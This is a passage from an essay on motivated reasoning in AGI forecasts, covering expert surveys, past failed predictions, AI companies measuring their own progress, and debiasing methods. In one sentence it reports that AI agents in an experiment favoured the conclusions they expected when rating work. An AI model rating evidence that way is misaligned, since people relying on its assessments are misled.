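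She also argued that AI researchers discourage criticism. Hubert Dreyfus recalled that after he published his attack on the field in 1965, his colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA, made a point of eating with him in public. In 2018 Marcus said on Twitter that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, needed additions before it could reason. Some researchers replied that he should offer a solution or make his case at scientific conferences rather than in magazines. Taylor objected that critics can be right that a method won't work even if they don't know what will. If critics must always propose another route to AGI, their criticism becomes another account of how AGI might arrive soon.

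Her essay opens with an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that publishing them might help someone build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a "really good lie", since nobody could disprove it. The secrecy could also have been sincere, and outsiders can't tell which it was. A physicist who realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible, for example, would have had good reason not to explain how.

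Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic but disputed much of the rest. He objected first to the word "scam". Taylor had written that most of the people involved were not consciously lying, and that she mainly meant bias they had hidden from themselves. Alexander replied that this is not fraud, and that people would be rightly offended if critics called their honest mistakes lies. He expanded on this in the post *Against Lie Inflation*. Taylor answered that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not its founder knows what he is doing.

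Taylor is right that investors lose their money in either case, but the distinction matters for fixing the problem because better reasoning won't stop someone from lying.

Alexander also pointed out that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits, so a theory about business funding did not explain their views. Another reader replied that non-profits and academics also have incentives to exaggerate, because a technology with great opportunities and risks creates work for experts who advise on it. This is a fair reply, but a theory that businesses, charities and universities all exaggerate for their own reasons fits almost any pattern of opinion.

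His main objection was that Taylor had looked for bias in only one direction. He thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about pressures towards long timelines, so the existence of hers was no evidence that the overall bias was towards short ones. Another reader said such an essay might mention that most researchers in 2019 considered long timelines more respectable, and that many remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much.

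Taylor acknowledged some pressure towards mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines, but said she could not have written an equally strong essay about it without lying. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing. Their answers would have been better evidence than either Taylor or Alexander had, because they would have covered pressure in both directions.

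Six years later, a reader who had joined the discussion wrote that they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact. The reader now thought the enthusiasts had been right in 2019 that AI was underrated, "whatever their incentives". That doesn't refute Taylor's claim about AGI, since the 20 years have not passed and she never said she was certain. But language models would have badly surprised anyone who ignored the enthusiasts because of their incentives.

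### Does affiliation predict opinion?

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought this would be 50 and 90 per cent likely. The medians were:

| Group | Replies | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 |
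| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 |

The people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, about ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did. But 65 per cent of the AGI group replied, compared with 29 per cent of the most-cited authors and 10 per cent of the Greek association. If people who found the question silly didn't reply, the other groups' true medians may have been even later.

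Researchers in industry and universities also differ in how far they trust companies. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in 2024. Of those at universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. This could be because people think better of whoever pays them, but it could just as well be because people who distrust companies don't apply to work for them.

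Medicine has much better evidence on how financial interests affect research findings, because companies and independent researchers have run thousands of comparable studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers examining studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, we would expect about 64 in 100 sponsored studies to find the same.

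The sponsored studies did at least as well on the standard checks of quality, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random. They did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The difference in results must have come from something those checks don't cover. A company can run a trial that passes every check but compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, or it can leave a disappointing trial unpublished. AI companies have similar choices. OpenAI's results table for GPT-6 Astra, for example, contained accurate numbers but compared scores from different harnesses.

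A manufacturer may also get better results because it sponsors only drugs it already has good reason to think will work. The AI surveys are hard to interpret for a similar reason. People at AI companies might expect AGI sooner because they profit from saying so, because people who already expected it were keener to join, or because they have seen models that outsiders haven't.

Surveying people before they take the job would help separate these explanations. Suppose that staff at AI companies put the chance of AGI within ten years at 60 per cent on average and academics put it at 30, but that as students the future staff already said 50 per cent and the future academics 30. Then 20 points of the 30-point gap existed before anyone had shares, and the job can explain at most the other 10.

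That 10-point difference could still come from money, the influence of colleagues or better information. If inside information explains it, academics should move towards the staff's estimate once the companies release the models in question. If owning shares explains it, staff should become more doubtful after they sell. The surveys by Müller and Bostrom and by Pew did not follow people in this way, so neither can show how much of the difference is due to self-interest.

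People sometimes hold on to an opinion after giving up their financial interest in it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, when he thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2027. To keep his shares, he had to promise not to criticise the company. The New York Times reported that he refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. His refusal is good evidence that he wasn't repeating a sales pitch, but it doesn't make his forecast any more likely to be right. He has since become well known for forecasts of this kind, so his reputation now depends partly on them.

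### Companies that mark their own progress

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, made the measurements and declared success. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. That is consistent with OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction, but many readers would not expect it of a system called "automated".

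The same month, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads". The figure rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings. There is some reason to worry about this, because AI agents in Yang's experiments favoured the conclusions they already expected.

The index was low in February, so the raters can't often have wrongly credited Claude with projects led by people. If they had done so for one in ten of those projects, the index would have been around 10 per cent even if Claude had led nothing. The rise to 26 per cent is therefore hard to explain by generous rating alone, unless Anthropic changed the raters or the work became harder to classify. An outsider could check by rating a random sample of the same projects without knowing which month each came from.

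Companies also publish findings that seem to go against their interests. Anthropic has reported that it found no sustained twofold acceleration in the pace of AI progress. A company that wanted investors to believe that AI was rapidly improving itself would have preferred the opposite result, which is a reason to trust the finding more than a boast. But Anthropic's safety policy attaches extra duties to models that greatly speed up AI research, and a finding of modest acceleration helps it avoid them, so whether the finding goes against its interests depends on which interest was stronger.

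### Words chosen to prompt governments

In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Later reports suggested that he had used urgent language on purpose, based on an interview in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), where he said he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare more urgently for powerful AI. "This is partly why I use some of the terms I used," he said, calling them "a little bit provocative".

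He admitted to choosing striking words but not to changing a predicted date. That is not a confession of strategic overstatement, which would require him to have claimed more than he believed. A few hours after the speech, he told Semafor that his team had debated the line "back and forth" and that he had wanted to be "authentic" about his views on AGI. He also said that by "the singularity" he meant the present era. That is a much weaker claim than the word usually implies, and many of his listeners probably thought he meant the stronger one.

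His stated dates did move closer, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, in May that it might come around 2030, and later that it could take only two to three years. In May he attributed his growing confidence partly to progress with AI agents. Someone who wanted to alarm governments might have shortened his dates in the same way, but so might someone honestly impressed by the agents. In April he also listed abilities that AI still lacked, such as learning continuously from experience, which would be odd to emphasise if he only wanted to cause alarm.

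In July, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported Hassabis's proposal for a body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if dangers grew. A reader can reasonably treat his dates as his real estimates and his choice of words as part of a political campaign. But now that he has said he picks some terms for their effect, readers can infer less from his tone about how worried he is.

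### What a motive can and cannot show

OpenAI had an obvious interest in arguing that ARC Prize's harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol's score too low. A motive like this may be a good reason to check an argument carefully, but rejecting the argument because of it would be a mistake, since OpenAI's motives don't affect whether the harness discards a model's reasoning. Outsiders could check for themselves, because ARC Prize publishes its testing code and any developer can use OpenAI's two settings. Once someone has checked an argument, the motive behind it gives no further reason to doubt it.

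The situation is different when people have only someone's word to go on. Suppose an executive says that his company's unreleased model can do any office job, and he won't let outsiders test it. His statement is evidence only to the extent that he would be less likely to make it if it were false. A listener who at first gives the claim a 20 per cent chance of being true might reason as follows, with invented probabilities:

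| Speaker | Chance he says it if true | Chance he says it if false | Listener's estimate if he says it | Listener's estimate if he denies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 0.95 | 0.05 | 83% | 1.3% |
| Gains if people believe it | 0.99 | 0.50 | 33% | 0.5% |
| Would say it in any case | 1 | 1 | 20% | (never denies it) |

The executive's motive lowers the listener's estimate from 83 to 33 per cent, although the words are the same. It also makes a denial more convincing, because someone who profits from the claim would rarely deny it if it were true.

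If a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI is near, hearing someone say that it is should not lower that estimate, however strong the speaker's motive. A salesman who would praise any product gives us no information about this one, so his praise is no reason to think it is bad. Enthusiasts make the corresponding mistake if they conclude that AGI must be near because a sceptic sells books about the failures of AI.

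## In which direction have forecasts erred?

Judgements about AGI are easiest to check when they are stated as dated forecasts. People have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and the forecasts about AI that have come due missed in both directions. Those about AGI itself look more one-sided, partly because a predicted date can prove too early but not too late until AGI arrives.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

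Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, or the 50 per cent date if the forecaster gave one. Some cases took guesswork, since "within thirty years" can mean a range or a deadline.

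People tended to predict that human-level AI was about twenty years away, regardless of when they were writing. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the predictions as expert, and 21 of those (34 per cent) gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

Twenty years is a convenient forecast because it is soon enough to make the work seem important but far enough away that nobody is likely to refute it during the forecaster's career. An honest person with no real basis for a date might also settle on twenty years because it is a round number.

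Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasts reflect a wish to escape death. According to the "Maes-Garreau law", AI experts predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. About 20 per cent would have done so if people had picked dates at random from the fifty years around their expected death.

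The paper is best known for its finding that experts' predictions looked just like those of laypeople. That finding rests on a mistake, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how people reached their predictions, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An expert who built a model therefore counted as a layperson, and a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept that this was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions:

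| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working on AGI are the most optimistic group, as they were in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Armstrong still sees a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the last, though he warns that the data are very sparse.

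All fifteen failed predictions were too early, which is the only way a prediction can fail before human-level AI arrives. If a 1970 forecast gave a date of 1990, we already know it was too early, but we can't know that about a date of 2060 for decades. Armstrong and Sotala's database may also contain too many early dates. AI Impacts points out that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. His survey covered about ten times as many people as the well-known public predictions of that period, but the database apparently counts it as one prediction.

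### Errors that need no motive

Experts judge best when they do the same kind of task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. AGI forecasters have never had that kind of feedback, so little corrects their overconfidence, the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow or probabilities too close to 0 or 100 per cent. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) found that experts were generally overconfident. Overconfident forecasts can be too early or too late. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that AGI will come between 2035 and 2040 is overconfident whether it comes in 2029 or 2070.

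The planning fallacy leads people to underestimate how long their own projects will take, because they imagine the steps going to plan instead of asking how long similar projects took. If a robotics project has five steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is only 33 per cent (0.8^5). A manager can therefore be right that each step will probably finish on time and still announce a launch date she will probably miss. Armstrong and Sotala cite research suggesting that managers estimate projects quite well if they aren't directly involved in them.

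They also distinguish work that mainly takes effort and money from work that needs a new idea. People can forecast the first kind fairly well. In 2012 they gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind and took its age as a hint that it was probably not about to be solved. Terence Tao and the forecasters on Metaculus later erred on the late side about when it would be solved. If AGI needs new ideas, the planning fallacy may affect the people trying to build it, but there is no general reason for outsiders to err early rather than late.

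Anchoring means starting from a given number and adjusting it too little. At the end of 2024, a survey by the website AI Digest gave people a starting figure of $4.7 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and asked them to predict the figure a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was $16 billion and the actual revenue was $30.4 billion. The starting figure was partly out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August. The right figure was about $6.4 billion, and many people assumed revenue would double or triple. Tripling the right figure gives $19.2 billion, so the bad anchor explains less than a quarter of the error. Most of the error came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year, which few people expected.

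### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Framing can change a forecast much more than an outdated number did. In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the same prospect in two ways, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. One question asked when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. The other asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. It excluded jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

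| Wording | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for automating every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it is 69 years later. One possible reason is that researchers who got the occupations question had to say first when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Picturing a robot surgeon may have made full automation harder for them to believe in, whereas "every task" brings no particular job to mind.

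*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had also found this gap in an earlier survey of 352 researchers. They gave full automation of labour a 50 per cent chance within 122 years, much later than their date for machines that outperform people at all tasks.

The researchers' hopes about AGI can't easily explain the gap between their answers to two wordings of the question. But people's hopes may well affect which date they quote afterwards. An enthusiast can truthfully write that AI researchers expect human-level machines by 2047, and a sceptic can just as truthfully write that they expect full automation in 2116.

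### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

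The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across that result and three language-model benchmarks, the experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

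Participants in the same tournament were too optimistic about clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured about a thirtieth as much carbon dioxide from the air as the superforecasters had predicted, and a sixtieth as much as the experts had. A general distrust of new technology therefore can't explain their caution about AI. Across all the questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

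Since 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

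A reader's comment under the post makes this result less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total solved by AI. By the formula in the section on robots, the 95 per cent interval for its score of 33 per cent runs from 15 to 58 per cent. The experts were probably too cautious, but the set is too small to tell by how much.

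A forecast from the spring of 2026 also looks too low. The panel's experts expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

People who already expected fast progress did better on benchmarks. Half of the 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

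| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
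| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were too high on one benchmark and public concern, too low on two benchmarks and revenue, and almost exactly right on the other two. One participant, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. People usually accuse AI forecasters of overrating AI's effect on the economy, not underrating it. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later, so accuracy on these questions over one year is weak evidence of whose AGI date is right.

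### The panel's scenario question

One LEAP question may have pushed answers in the other direction. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 per cent chance.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objects that even the slow scenario assumes a lot, including robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional human help. At the time, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, though that question set stricter conditions. Anyone who expected AI to stall also had to choose the slow scenario, and could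 have taken it as a baseline and adjusted upwards. One of the report's authors replied that the question asked only which scenario would match best, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The dispute would be easier to settle if the institute had also tried a version with a lower starting point.

A second problem was that the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how probable each scenario was. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that an expert's best answer to this question can differ from the probability she gives the scenario. Suppose she thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 per cent to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20,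 or about 36 per cent. That is her best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalised the square of the error. If the rule had penalised the absolute error, her best answer would have been 20 per cent.

At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid". It defended asking about the panel because someone can score such an answer in 2030, even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. It also pointed out that its main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. Both points are fair, but nobody knows which question the experts thought they were answering.

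### Forecasts that were too fast

Some confident predictions of sudden breakthroughs have failed. *2025 in AI predictions* grades several of them. It rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as "mostly false". The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI, meaning a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could, by the end of that year. The company did not. Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, though Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, less than eleven months after his deadline.

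A more careful attempt is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland and three others. In it, AI companies automate their own research and create superintelligence by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, and that a detailed story is more useful than a vague one but less likely to come true. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by co-author Scott Alexander, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". It defends Kokotajlo's record by pointing to a forecast from 2021 that was mostly right. That forecast erred in both directions. American limits on chip exports and AI's victory over people at the board game Diplomacy came earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, while the wave of AI propaganda he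 expected did not come.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in the AI 2027 scenario's first year ran at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive after about three years and one month.

The average combines very different results. One of the scenario's authors said in a comment on Second Thoughts that revenue had grown faster than predicted, but the published score of 80 per cent averaged it with company valuations. Uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up developers' work, scored only 17 per cent. The author said this was mostly because they had changed their minds about how large uplift had been at the start. In an invented example, they believed in April 2025 that uplift was 20 per cent and predicted a rise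 to 50, but now think it started at 5 and has reached 25. That is a rise of 20 points instead of 30, or 67 per cent of the predicted pace. Measured from the old starting point, the rise is only 5 points, or 17 per cent of the predicted pace.

Critics also attacked the model behind the scenario's dates, which extrapolated METR's time horizon. In one version, each doubling of the horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T, all the later ones together take only nine times as long:

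T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at one minute or one hour. titotal objected in 2025 that assuming a speeding-up curve largely fixed the answer in advance, and that past data did not support the assumption well. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but defended the curve, because an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This argument gives a reason to expect the doublings to speed up at some point if AGI is coming, but it doesn't show when.

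The authors have since revised the model. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that their dates have become slightly earlier and their evidence better. The model now forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is narrower than AGI, so the forecast does not give a date for AGI.

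### Developers who felt faster

The AI Futures Project explains on its blog that it changed the estimate of uplift it had used in *AI 2027* because of an experiment METR published after the scenario came out. In 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

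The programmers may have misjudged their speed because work can feel faster when it takes less effort, and because people easily forget the minutes they spend waiting for an answer or correcting it. These explanations are simpler than a wish for the tools to help, though the programmers may have had that wish too. Economists and machine-learning researchers who were not doing the tasks predicted time savings of nearly 40 per cent, so the error was not limited to people using a tool they liked. The trial shows that a person's impression of having saved time is poor evidence that they did. Its results are weaker evidence about other programmers or later models, because these 16 knew their projects unusually well and used the tools of early 2025.

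In February 2026, METR reported a selection problem in its attempt to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Some programmers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. If AI halves the time for four of a programmer's ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves her two hours in ten, or 20 per cent. If she holds back those four tasks, the experiment finds no saving. METR's new estimates suggested a speed-up, but it considered them unreliable and probably too low.

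A sceptic who still quotes the first trial's 19 per cent slowdown as a fact about AI in general is generalising from a small group who used old tools. An enthusiast could misread the follow-up by treating people's refusal to work without AI as proof that it makes them faster, even though the first trial showed that people can feel faster when they are slower.

### What a one-sided error shows about motive

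Forecasts about AI are not independent. Better training methods for language models can raise scores in mathematics, reading and general knowledge together, so a forecaster who didn't foresee those methods will be too low on all three. The tournament's misses on AI may therefore all come from one surprise, which would make them weaker evidence of bias than independent misses. If ten forecasts were independent, and each was as likely to be too high as too low, all ten would miss on the same side only about once in 500 times.

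It also matters whether forecasters err in the direction they hope for. Three-quarters of the people in AI Digest's survey thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They presumably didn't want human-level AI soon, yet half of them expected it by 2030. Desirability bias doesn't explain that, though confirmation bias might. But attachment to a belief in rapid progress wouldn't explain why forecasts of AI companies' revenue were half what the companies went on to earn.

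The tournament's errors are more consistent with wishful thinking. Many people want cheap clean hydrogen and many fear powerful AI, and the participants overestimated progress on hydrogen and underestimated it on AI. But they would have made the same errors if they had misjudged how fast software improves compared with factories. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask forecasters beforehand what they hope for, as Tappin and his colleagues did with voters in 2016. If hopes affect forecasts, people who agree on the evidence but want different outcomes should err in different directions.

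### Current dates for AGI

Forecasts of AGI still differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are not predicting the same thing:

| Forecasters | What they are predicting | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 (median) |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (50% chance) |
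| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 (50% chance) |
| AI Digest's respondents, end of 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2030 (median) |

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains LEAP's demanding definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Because only non-physical tasks count, a system might meet the definition without being able to button a shirt, but it would have to be better than the average accountant, lawyer and programmer.

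The panel's dates also assume that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. The panel's median date of 2050 therefore implies a roughly 40 per cent overall chance of AGI by that year. Its 75 per cent date of 2065 implies about 60 per cent, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent between 2050 and 2065.

AI executives have named much earlier dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying at Davos in 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. His company has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all, but calls for more precision. The post proposes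 a stricter, checkable definition and puts the chance that AI will meet it by early 2027 at about 6 per cent.

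## Which safeguards reduce the bias?

It is hard to prove that someone's hopes affected their judgement, so the most useful safeguards work without such proof. Some change how a person thinks, while others have people make commitments before the results arrive, bring opponents together or tighten the rules of testing. None of them protects all five points where bias can enter: the choice of test, how it is run, the interpretation of the result, the definition of AGI and the forecast.

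### Considering the opposite

Five years after the death penalty experiment, two of the psychologists who ran it tested a remedy with a colleague. In *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), they attributed the bias to people's failure to think of possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 people, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were led to consider the opposite possibility, either by instructions or by materials that highlighted it. Others were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced the bias more than being told to be fair.

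Asking someone to be fair may do little if she already thinks she is, but asking her to consider the opposite gives her a specific task. For example, before the engineer blames the camera for her robot's failure with towels, she can ask whether she would have checked the camera if the robot had succeeded. Considering the opposite mainly reduces bias in how people interpret a result.

Later experiments had mixed results. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that an anchor influenced experts less after they had listed arguments against it. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* describes a puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. People usually propose sets that fit their first guess, but those who had learned to use opposites solved the puzzle significantly more often.

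The gains were smaller in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, where people judged a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered their stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 73.5 to 68.2 per cent, but made no clear difference to their ratings of its service. The drop in likelihood is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which leaves out the possibility that the technique makes the bias worse.

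The test closest to judging AI research found no benefit from explaining an alternative outcome. In *Does mental simulation of alternative research outcomes reduce bias in predicted results?*, people first explained why taking notes by hand might improve test scores. Some then explained the benefits of taking notes on a laptop, but their predictions did not differ from those of a baseline group.

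The technique takes little effort and sometimes helps, but people can easily apply it superficially. An enthusiast who imagines only a weak case against AGI will become more confident. The technique also doesn't reduce strategic overstatement, because that is deliberate.

### Training and scored forecasts

Training gives people more practice than a single instruction does. In *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, Axt and To (2024) describe an interactive course that provokes confirmation bias, shows people how biased they were and explains why. The course reduced the bias on new problems, and business students who had taken it did better on a case study that often elicits the bias. But training does not always carry over. In another experiment, a lesson in logic helped only when it combined abstract principles with examples.

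Forecasting tournaments provide evidence from real events. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes them as competitions on equal terms that show which people, teams or algorithms estimate probabilities best. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on a four-year series of tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community, in which a training module that took less than an hour improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent compared with a control group.

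They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the forecast probability of an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.20, an improvement of 6 to 11 per cent would lower their average to between 0.188 and 0.178.

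The squared error also penalises exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster privately gives an event a 30 per cent chance. If she reports 30 per cent, she should expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she reports 60 per cent to impress an audience, she should expect 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30. Lower scores are better, and her expected score is lowest when she reports the probability she believes.

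In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found support for training, for teaming, which lets forecasters share their reasoning, and for tracking, which groups the best performers together.

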